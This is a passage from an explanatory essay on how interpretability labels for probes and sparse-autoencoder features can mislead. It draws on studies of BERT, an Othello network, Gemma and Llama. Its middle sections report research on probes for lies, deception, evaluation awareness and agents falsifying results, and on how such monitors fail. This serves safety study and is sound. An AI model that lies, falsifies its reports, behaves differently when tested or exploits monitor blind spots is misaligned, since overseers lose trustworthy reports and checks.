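| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
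| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the start and end of phrases much more accurately than chance, yet removing that information made BERT's word predictions very slightly better. Removing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions much more than removing random directions did. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

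The random comparison matters because these removals can be large. Eliminating information about detailed parts of speech meant removing 585 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy by nearly 38 percentage points. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back and retrained the last step of the model. For parts of speech, accuracy returned nearly to its original level or rose above it, which suggests that the missing labels were enough to account for the drop.

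The result for phrases applies only to the final step. Elazar and colleagues think earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries reduced accuracy by only 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can find, so the later calculation could still use the same property in another form. The name "phrase boundary direction" would therefore fairly describe what an observer can read from BERT's last layer, but it would be a poor guide to how BERT chooses a word.

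### Black and white, or mine and yours

A probe can also succeed with a label that is only related to the property the network tracks. The best-known case is a network trained on Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

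Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random Othello games. The network received no rules and no picture of the board. Its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when they picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data.

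They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 per cent. Probes with a hidden layer reached an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with different labels. They asked whether each disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These are their best results for each kind of probe:

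| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let t be 1 if black is the current player and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then m·t, where 1 means black and −1 means white.

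| m | t | Colour m·t | Linear score αm + βt + γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (black) | α + β + γ |
| −1 | −1 | 1 (black) | −α − β + γ |
| 1 | −1 | −1 (white) | α − β + γ |
| −1 | 1 | −1 (white) | −α + β + γ |

The two scores for black add up to 2γ, as do the two scores for white, so no choice of α, β and γ can make both black scores higher than both white ones. If the four cases are equally common, every linear score has zero correlation with colour.

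The linear colour probe's 75 per cent accuracy fits this explanation. In Li and colleagues' data, about 47 per cent of squares are empty. A probe that classified every empty square correctly and assigned colours to the rest at random would be right about 47 + 26.5 = 73.5 per cent of the time.

A nonlinear probe has no such difficulty, because

$$m\,t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|m+t| - |m-t|\big)$$

and two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value, as they did for the invoice and the payment. The high accuracy of the nonlinear probe is therefore compatible with a network that stores m and t and never multiplies them. The probe could be doing the multiplication. An untrained network is no safeguard against this, because it does not supply a usable m in the first place.

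If Li and colleagues had tested only positions in which black was the current player, t would always have been 1 and the labels "black" and "mine" would have been identical. A linear probe would have found a nearly perfect "black direction", but that direction would have given the wrong colour for nearly every disc on white's turns.

Both teams checked that the network uses what their probes found. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matched a changed board, while Nanda and colleagues added a "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction. They each compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. When the change was a flipped disc, the predictions had on average 2.723 errors per position without an intervention, 0.12 with the nonlinear method and 0.10 with the linear one.

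These experiments show that the network uses information about the board, but they can't be used to choose between the two sets of labels. In any one position the current player is fixed, so changing a disc from black to white also changes it from mine to yours, or from yours to mine. The evidence for "mine" and "yours" is the simpler probe and the attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. These labels also fit the rules of the game, because whether a move is legal depends on whose discs surround whose. A network that uses "mine" and "yours" can therefore apply the same steps for both players.

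Nanda and colleagues take the case as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". Colour seemed the obvious property to look for because people see black and white discs. But finding a property with a simple linear probe does not guarantee that its label is the natural one. They imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly, but squared distance may be more useful to a network that calculates gravity.

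Even the better labels do not fully explain how the network finds legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often represents the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may use shortcuts when few empty squares remain, though changing the board still changed its moves in these positions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models trained on Othello learned similar features of the board, so the result does not depend on one network.

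### Probes for truth and lies

The rules of Othello determine every label exactly, which made it possible to find the mistake. Labels such as "true" and "deceptive" are harder to check. Researchers often train truth probes on simple statements about which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that such probes also work on logical combinations of statements and on short answers to questions. But it warns that the probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs, since language models learn by imitating human text.

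Some evidence suggests that the truth probe does not track popular belief alone. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained another probe to detect what people in a past era believed, and its direction was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's. The paper does not rule out that the truth probe tracks coherence, or how likely a statement is as text. The phrase "the truth direction" may also wrongly imply that there is only one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that the direction changes from layer to layer, appears earlier for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and is affected by the instructions in the prompt.

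In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of possible confusions. They asked three language models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 true and false answers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the same model's answer as an ordinary assistant.

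In the original data, every false answer followed a prompt that described a character, and every true one followed the standard prompt. A probe could separate them by detecting the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. They built three further tests in which the true answer scores badly on something that usually goes with truth:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more likely one.
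- Character's belief: the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 is "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B and some of the probes. A score near 1 means the probe almost always ranked true answers above false ones.

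| What the probe learned from | Original data | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
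| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first four probes have similar scores on the original data. Two of them fall below chance with the same character prompt, and all four fall far below it on the compliance test. The lowest score, 0.032, means the probe ranked the false answer above the true one in about 97 per cent of pairs. "Follows the instruction" would describe its scores on this test much better than "honest".

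Part of the failure with characters depends on the definition of a lie. An actor who says that the Earth is flat isn't lying, and a probe that followed the character's beliefs could reasonably be called a "belief probe". Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition for safety reasons, because a false answer can harm a user no matter why it was given. The compliance test does not depend on that definition, since nobody in the prompt believes that 7 + 6 = 11.

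The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training data included questions with an order to give the wrong answer, so that neither compliance nor likelihood could substitute for truth. Its perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove these confusions. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, since the training data contained none. But other confusions probably remain. In another model, Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

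Probes for deception more broadly have a similar record. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, notes that they reach AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but are fragile when the data change. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, detected deceptive arguments with more than 90 per cent accuracy in their best case. They also removed directions one after another, as in amnesic probing, and found between 20 and nearly 100 that carried information about deception, depending on the model. Some of these could be different correlates of deception in the training examples, and none is obviously *the* deception direction.

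*Rift* (2026), however, reports that a probe built on Qwen models detected deception in two other model families, in a different format, and in other languages, although text length may have affected the result for one model. The probe is therefore unlikely to depend on an accident of one dataset, but it could still be tracking something that correlates with deception in all these models. Developers train most chat models to follow instructions, so a probe that tracked compliance might transfer just as well.

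### Probes for evaluation awareness

If a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, safety tests will overestimate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Researchers have therefore looked for "evaluation awareness" in activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes by subtracting the average activation on text about ordinary use from the average on text about being tested. It compared these probes with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions.

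Those comparisons leave out the layout of the prompt. Test questions often have a fixed format, such as four options marked A to D, while real users write freely. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from source by rewriting users' requests as exam questions and by taking informal text from a dialogue test. She trained one probe on the usual contrast, exam questions against user chats of matched length, and another on all four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" in Llama 3.1-8B.

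| Prompt | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions from benchmarks | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Informal text from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual probe's output depended on the format of the text and hardly at all on its source. Rewriting users' requests in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on the output, so the probe was responding to the template, not the style.

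Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept. It may have, but both kinds of "deployment" prompt came from the same collection of user chats, so the probe may instead have learned to recognise the topics that users ask about. It also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, although those prompts exist only to test models, so "evaluation" may be an inaccurate name for what it detects.

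Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, also support the idea that models represent the difference between tests and ordinary use. They asked open models to judge which of the two a prompt came from, and then reworded the prompts. One model's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, but a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The activations therefore still contained the information when the model's answers had become unreliable.

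This result rules out a dependence on exact wording. It is weaker evidence against a dependence on topic, because a good paraphrase keeps the topic the same. Probes built from separate pairs of prompts reached at most 0.86 on the same kind of question, so part of the 0.98 may be specific to that set of questions.

Nayan and colleagues also added the direction to the activations of Llama 3.1-8B at three layers. This changed how often the model classified prompts as tests and how often it complied with harmful requests, while random directions had no such effect, so the direction does influence behaviour. However, only one of 15 correlations between different measures of evaluation awareness across models was significant, and how well a probe worked did not predict how well the model itself could recognise a test.

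Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap between a probe's scores on individual prompts and what the models wrote in response. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair began "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At its best layer, the direction separated user chats from a benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models tested. But a prompt's score was only weakly correlated with whether the model wrote about being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was lower than the best correlation from random directions.

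Pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side made models write more often about being tested. The average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, depending on the model. But adding a direction derived from the words "AI evaluator" might make any text about evaluators more likely. To support the name "evaluation awareness", an experiment would also have to show that the model treats its own situation as a test, for example by changing its answers to prompts that never mention a test.

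### Useful monitors with doubtful names

People who run AI systems may not need the right name for the direction a probe uses. If the probe's score reliably rises when an AI agent falsifies its results, they can use the score to decide which records to read.

*AgentDecept* (2026) replayed records of Gemini models using software tools through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to that second model's activations. A probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. Its scores show that text in which Gemini falsified something produces recognisable activations in another model that reads it. They cannot measure Gemini's intentions, because no part of Gemini was running. The probe can still be a useful monitor, though the paper recommends such probes only as an additional source of evidence.

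A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a good alarm. With the threshold set so that 2 per cent of neutral turns triggered an alarm, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the records with falsification. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent. If 10 in every 1,000 records contained falsification and the 2 per cent rate applied to whole records, the monitor would flag about 6 of the 10 and about 20 of the other 990, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Records with many turns would produce more false alarms. The monitor may still be worthwhile, because a person would have to read about 26 records instead of 1,000.

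The name also matters when someone decides where to use the monitor. A probe that actually tracks broken instructions may catch a model that lies against its developer's orders. But if a user tells the model to lie, the false answer follows the instruction, and von Klinski and colleagues' compliance test suggests that the same probe could rate that answer as more honest than a true one. Someone who knows the monitor only as a "lie detector" would have no reason to expect this. A label that gives the training contrast, such as "separates true from false statements about cities and translations", makes it clearer which situations still need testing.

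## Labels written from the examples that activate a feature

A large sparse autoencoder can have millions of features. People can't read enough activating passages to name them all, so language models now write most of the labels.

### How a language model writes and scores a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Later researchers applied the same procedure to sparse autoencoders. It has four steps:

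1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record how active the neuron is on each token.
2. Give GPT-4 some of the passages with their activations, and ask for a short description of what activates the neuron.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and some passages without activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the label's score.

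Many later studies ask for simpler predictions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, use three scores, for each of which guessing would give 0.5:

- Detection: a model reads the label and decides which passages activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: some tokens in each passage are marked, and a model decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature.
- Embedding: a program turns the label and the passages into vectors and checks whether the label is closer to the activating passages than to the others.

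*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, which it describes as similar to earlier results. So about a quarter of the judgements made using a typical label are wrong.

All of these scores depend on which passages the test includes. For example, a feature might be strongly active on rain and weakly active on plans that fall through. A model given only the strongest examples would label it "rain".

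| Sentence | Activation | Prediction from "rain" |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain flooded the road | 10 | 10 |
| It rained all weekend | 9 | 10 |
| Rain stopped the match | 8 | 10 |
| The airline cancelled the flight | 3 | 0 |
| They postponed the wedding | 2 | 0 |
| The band called off its tour | 2 | 0 |
| She bought a blue car | 0 | 0 |
| Seven is a prime number | 0 | 0 |
| The soup needs salt | 0 | 0 |

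If the test contains only the top three and bottom three sentences, the correlation is 0.99. Adding the middle three lowers it only to 0.96, even though the label is wrong about all of them, because the large activations dominate the correlation. "Rain" fits only half of the six sentences that activate the feature.

A feature's contribution to the reconstruction is proportional to its activation, so a weak activation matters less in any single sentence. But if failed plans are at least four times as common as rain in ordinary text, they account for more of this feature's total activity than rain does.

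### High scores for inaccurate labels

A label can also be too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues calculated their scores on ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The five strongest would all contain "2000", so the mistake could show up only if a random passage contained "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent.

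Huang and colleagues therefore tested labels on text chosen to expose both kinds of error. They measured

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{inputs that fit the label}}$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{inputs that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{inputs that activate the neuron}}$$

Precision is low if the label is too broad, and recall is low if it is too narrow. The label "rain" in the table has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

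They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fit the label.

The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. About a third of the text that fitted a label left its neuron inactive, and half of the text that activated a neuron did not fit its label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a Wednesday but not to a Thursday, and it also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The test was strict, because it counted any activation above zero. But these labels had the best scores, and among them a higher score did not indicate a more accurate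 label.

Some labels were too vague to test properly. More than 30 per cent of the labels in the full dataset contained the phrase "related to". Another label was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for labels. A rule that matches only full stops is less pleasant to read, but everyone who applies it gets the same answer.

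### One neuron and three subjects

Even a label that fits every example that strongly activates a feature may hold for only one collection of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched each of several collections for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer.

| Source of the sentences | What the strongest examples had in common |
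|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date and describe an event |
| Novels | A character takes out an object, such as a walkie-talkie |

Someone who saw only one collection could reasonably have called the neuron a song neuron, a history neuron or something else, depending on the collection. The neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections.

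They think the patterns come partly from how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences about similar things have similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together and to resemble one another. Similarly, the ten heaviest books might all be tax codes in a law library and atlases in a school library, even though scales measure only weight.

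The strongest examples also tend to be unusual sentences. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The most unusual 1 per cent of the Quora questions made up 48 per cent of all the top examples, but the illusion remained when the researchers left those questions out.

Some of BERT's neurons do track something that holds across different kinds of text, but a list of ten striking sentences is a poor way to find it. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each collection into five groups by how strongly they activated it, then counted how often each of 915 common words appeared in each group. For 1.9 per cent of word-neuron pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups in all four collections. If the groups were in random order, this would happen in one collection with probability 2/5!, or 1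 in 60, and in all four independent collections about once in 13 million.

### Random directions, networks and dictionaries

Bolukbasi and colleagues also asked annotators to look for patterns in the sentences with the highest activations along random directions in BERT's activation space. The annotators did not know whether they were looking at those sentences or at sentences drawn at random.

| Ten sentences from | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
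|---|---|---|
| The top examples for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| The top examples for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| The collection at random | 14% | 38% |

The examples that activated a random direction were as likely to share a pattern as those that activated a neuron. Random sentences seldom share a pattern, so these patterns are real, but they do not show that the network uses the direction as a unit.

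In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison from random directions to whole networks. They trained sparse autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random and labelled the features automatically. The labels scored about as well as labels for features from trained transformers.

An autoencoder can find a direction that is active on "Tuesday" even in an untrained transformer. Every occurrence of "Tuesday" enters the network as the same vector, and random layers scramble that vector without erasing what distinguishes it from others. The label "Tuesday" accurately describes the text that activates the feature, but it is not evidence that the network has learned to use the feature.

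Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead randomised the dictionary, freezing part of each autoencoder at random values and training only the rest. The resulting features rivalled those of fully trained autoencoders. This fits the explanation given for BERT, because if similar passages already lie close together, many different directions will pick out groups that look coherent.

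Like the control tasks for probes, these experiments show how high a score can be when the thing it is supposed to measure is absent. If features from a random network score 0.8, then a score of 0.8 in a trained network is evidence that the activating passages share a theme, but not that the network learned a concept. The experiments do not show that the features of trained networks are meaningless.

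### Features that are inactive on matching text

Labels for sparse autoencoder features have a source of error that labels for neurons lack, because the features only approximate what the network represents. A label may describe a coherent idea even though the feature responds to only some instances of it.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without labels. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate it and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. This is close to what Huang and colleagues call precision, but it uses a set of examples instead of a label, so a badly worded label cannot cause a low result.

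They applied the test to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features with labels that scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or less of the new text, and 23 on a fifth or less. People then judged 62 of the new passages that had failed to activate their features, without knowing which ones had failed. They rated 79 per cent of these indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 per cent of other passages that did activate the feature, so most of the failures were not due to flaws in the new text.

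Only about 6 per cent of these features had such low sensitivity, and most scored well. However, the test excluded features that were rare or needed a long context. These made up 79 per cent of the sample from this autoencoder and may behave differently. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

One known cause is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose a network represents mathematics by a direction **m** and algebra by a perpendicular direction **a**, both of length 1, so that text about algebra produces the activation **m** + **a**. A common form of training penalises the sum of the feature activations. The autoencoder can reconstruct the text in two ways:

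| Dictionary items in use | Activations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **m** and **a** | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| (**m** + **a**)/√2 alone | √2 | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are exact, but the second needs fewer active items. Training therefore favours an "algebra" item that includes the mathematics direction, and the "mathematics" item stays inactive on algebra. It still activates on geometry, so its strongest examples look like a complete sample of mathematics. Anyone who used it to find mathematical text would miss the algebra, even though the network represents algebra as mathematics.

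Kim and colleagues found a similar pair of features in Gemma-2-9b. One was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The other was active only on "state". Each seemed normal by itself, and an expert noticed that the first feature skipped "state" only by comparing the two lists of examples. An accurate label for that feature would be "begins with 'sta', except 'state'", but nobody would propose this after reading only the passages that activate it.

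### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

Accurate labels may also be less abstract than the ones a language model proposes. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined features from a public set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1-8B, using labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They began with a label that held up, "mentions of coffee and related terms". The feature was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and was more active on sentences more closely related to coffee. Amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

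Another feature, in layer 29 of 32, was labelled "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of its usual "coffin". A feature labelled "Morocco" responded to "mor", as in "morsel" and "morals".

Ronge and colleagues conclude that such cases undermine the claim that autoencoders extract human concepts. The coffin case is evidence against the label more than against the feature, which behaves consistently: "Responds to the token 'coff' and promotes it" correctly predicts both the activations and the effect at the funeral. Because the layer is so late, the model may also be preparing its next token there, and either word begins with "coff".

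Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but behaved differently. Within layer 18, five features had labels about coffee. The researchers chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and checked whether each feature responded most to its own terms. They could not tell the five apart this way. The labels would be little help to someone choosing which feature to amplify.

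One of the five, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison" and "We drank poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. "Something that somebody drinks" would be a better label, and it is closer to an operation because it picks out a word by its place in the sentence rather than its topic. The most common examples in ordinary text are wine and coffee, so a model that summarises them will name those drinks. Hoang and colleagues' pointer-like features should be especially easy to mislabel in this way, because they carry out the same operation on whatever the prompt supplies.

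Ronge and colleagues chose their cases by hand, so they cannot estimate how common such errors are. They also used autoencoders from the LlamaScope family, where Cho and colleagues found that removing a word's feature rarely had a lasting effect on the word's rank.

### The place where a feature is active

Labelling methods usually highlight the exact tokens on which a feature is active. These highlights can mislead because, in a transformer, attention may have carried over the information that caused the activation from other tokens. Ronge and colleagues describe a feature that was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". Someone who looked only at the highlighted word would call it an Africa feature.

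The problem is easier to see in images. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied a transformer that divides a picture into patches. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor in the background. They traced the activation back through the network to estimate how much each patch had contributed, and found that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature was active only when the picture contained both spilled pills and a frowning face. "Despair" is a reasonable summary of such scenes, but "pills and a frown" makes it easier to predict which new pictures would activate the feature.

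To check the tracing method, the researchers started with a blank image and added patches in order of estimated contribution. This restored the features' activations much better than adding the patches where the features were most active. They then inspected the first 100 features in each layer and marked any feature whose most active patches were not the source of its activation. They marked few in the early layers and about 14 per cent in layer 22, though these proportions depend on their own judgement. The mismatches were concentrated in features for abstract or combined ideas, such as "three".

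### What activates a feature and what it does

A label written from the text that activates a feature may not match the feature's effect on the model's output. Researchers test that effect by steering, which means amplifying or suppressing the feature while the model generates text.

Anthropic tested 29 features this way in *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024), a study of social bias. Ronge and colleagues report that amplifying "Neutrality and impartiality" reduced the model's score on a benchmark of biased answers, as the label would suggest. But features with labels about discrimination did not reliably increase or reduce discrimination. The same discussions of bias could activate a feature that leads the model to write more about bias, to avoid it, or to display it.

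Ronge and colleagues give further examples of surprising effects.

| Label | Beginning of the text | Normal continuation | With the feature amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of tennis | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer at strength 1, tennis at strength 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | A margarita | Coffee at strength 5, hot tea at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

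The tennis result may not contradict its label, because a feature can promote tennis more than any other sport and still produce soccer at low strength. Suppose the logits for baseball, soccer and tennis are 3, 2.8 and 1, and each unit of strength adds 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 respectively. At strength 1 they become 3.1, 3.3 and 2.5, so soccer is most likely. At strength 2 they become 3.2, 3.8 and 4.0, so tennis is most likely. Each result is also a single continuation, sampled with some randomness. The robin result is harder to explain in these ways, because it stayed the same at three strengths.

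Huang and colleagues had found a wider gap in GPT-2 XL. They picked neurons whose labels mentioned a concept, such as locations, and swapped those neurons' activations between prompts, such as questions about the capitals of two countries. On most tasks, this changed the answer no more often than swapping randomly chosen neurons did. Swapping neurons chosen by measuring their activations on the relevant words had a much larger effect. So GPT-2 XL has neurons that matter for these tasks, but the labels did not help find them.

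Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, score each feature twice. The input score measures how well the feature responds to a recognisable pattern in the text, and the output score measures how recognisably it affects what the model writes. Few features score highly on both. Steering worked much better once the researchers left out features with low output scores, which suggests that some earlier failures came from choosing features by labels that describe only their inputs.

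*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) bases the label itself on how a feature affects the model's output. One method lists the tokens that the feature's direction promotes, and another amplifies the feature and records which tokens become more likely. These labels predicted the effects of steering better than labels based on activating text, and combining both kinds of evidence worked best overall. A list of promoted tokens would probably have made the mistake in the "coff" label obvious, but it would reveal much less about the 6 + 9 feature, because that feature's effects are mostly indirect.

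### Curve detectors

Some labels based on activating examples have passed much harder tests. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies a group of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The pictures that most activated these neurons contained curved outlines, and each neuron responded most strongly to a different orientation. By itself, this is the kind of evidence that misled people about BERT's neuron 221.

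The researchers then drew artificial curves, varying their radius and orientation. These pictures contained no wheels, bowls or animals, so only the curve could account for the response. As a curve rotated, one neuron's activation fell and the neuron for the next orientation became more active. They also examined photographs from across the whole range of activation and found that imperfect curves and related shapes were more common at weaker activations.

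The weights gave separate evidence. A short arc is made of small line segments that gradually change direction, and each curve neuron has positive connections from earlier neurons that respond to lines and curves in positions and directions that fit its arc. It has negative connections from neurons that respond to curves facing the opposite way. In a later article, *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues set such weights by hand, without training, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

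The researchers did not rule out that something rare also activates these neurons, but the evidence for "curve detector" includes examples, stimuli that isolate curvature, and a mechanism that explains the response. Lehky and Sejnowski's hidden units show why it also matters how the network uses a neuron's output. Those units responded to bars of light, but the network used them to measure the curvature of surfaces. In InceptionV1, later neurons use the curve detectors to build circles, spirals and other curved shapes, so the name also suits their role.

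The label "curve" is easier to test because it is nearly a mathematical description. It names a geometric property that researchers can vary in a drawing program, whatever object the outline belongs to. If the researchers had named one of these neurons after the bowls or wheels in the pictures that activate it most, artificial curves would soon have shown that the name was too narrow. A label such as "Despair" is harder to test this way because nobody can draw despair on its own.

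### Improving the labels

The simplest improvement is to show the labelling model weaker examples too. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that labels written from examples across the range of activation scored significantly better than labels written from the strongest examples alone. Adding more examples eventually stopped helping. In the invented rain example, a single sentence about a cancelled flight might have prompted a better label. Examples from one collection would still not prevent the problem with neuron 221, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several collections. Liu and Deng work from the weights, so they don't have to choose any text.

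Kim and colleagues' DECODE system has a human expert review the labels. The expert sees the passages that activate a feature, labels by three language models, and three scores for each label, and decides whether the labels fit. If they don't, the expert judges whether the labelling models missed a pattern or the feature has none. A classifier trained on these decisions then makes them for the remaining features.

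Three experts spent about two hours each on a dictionary of 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9b. In their results, 45 to 51 per cent of the features had accurate labels, and another 43 to 46 per cent were "noisy", meaning they were active on unrelated passages with no clear pattern. Rewording a label cannot help when the feature is noisy, so if these figures are right, most of the remaining failures come from the dictionary rather than the labels.

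The figures are uncertain because each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features, and the classifier categorized the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from another language model. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over five categories. The experts' decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29.

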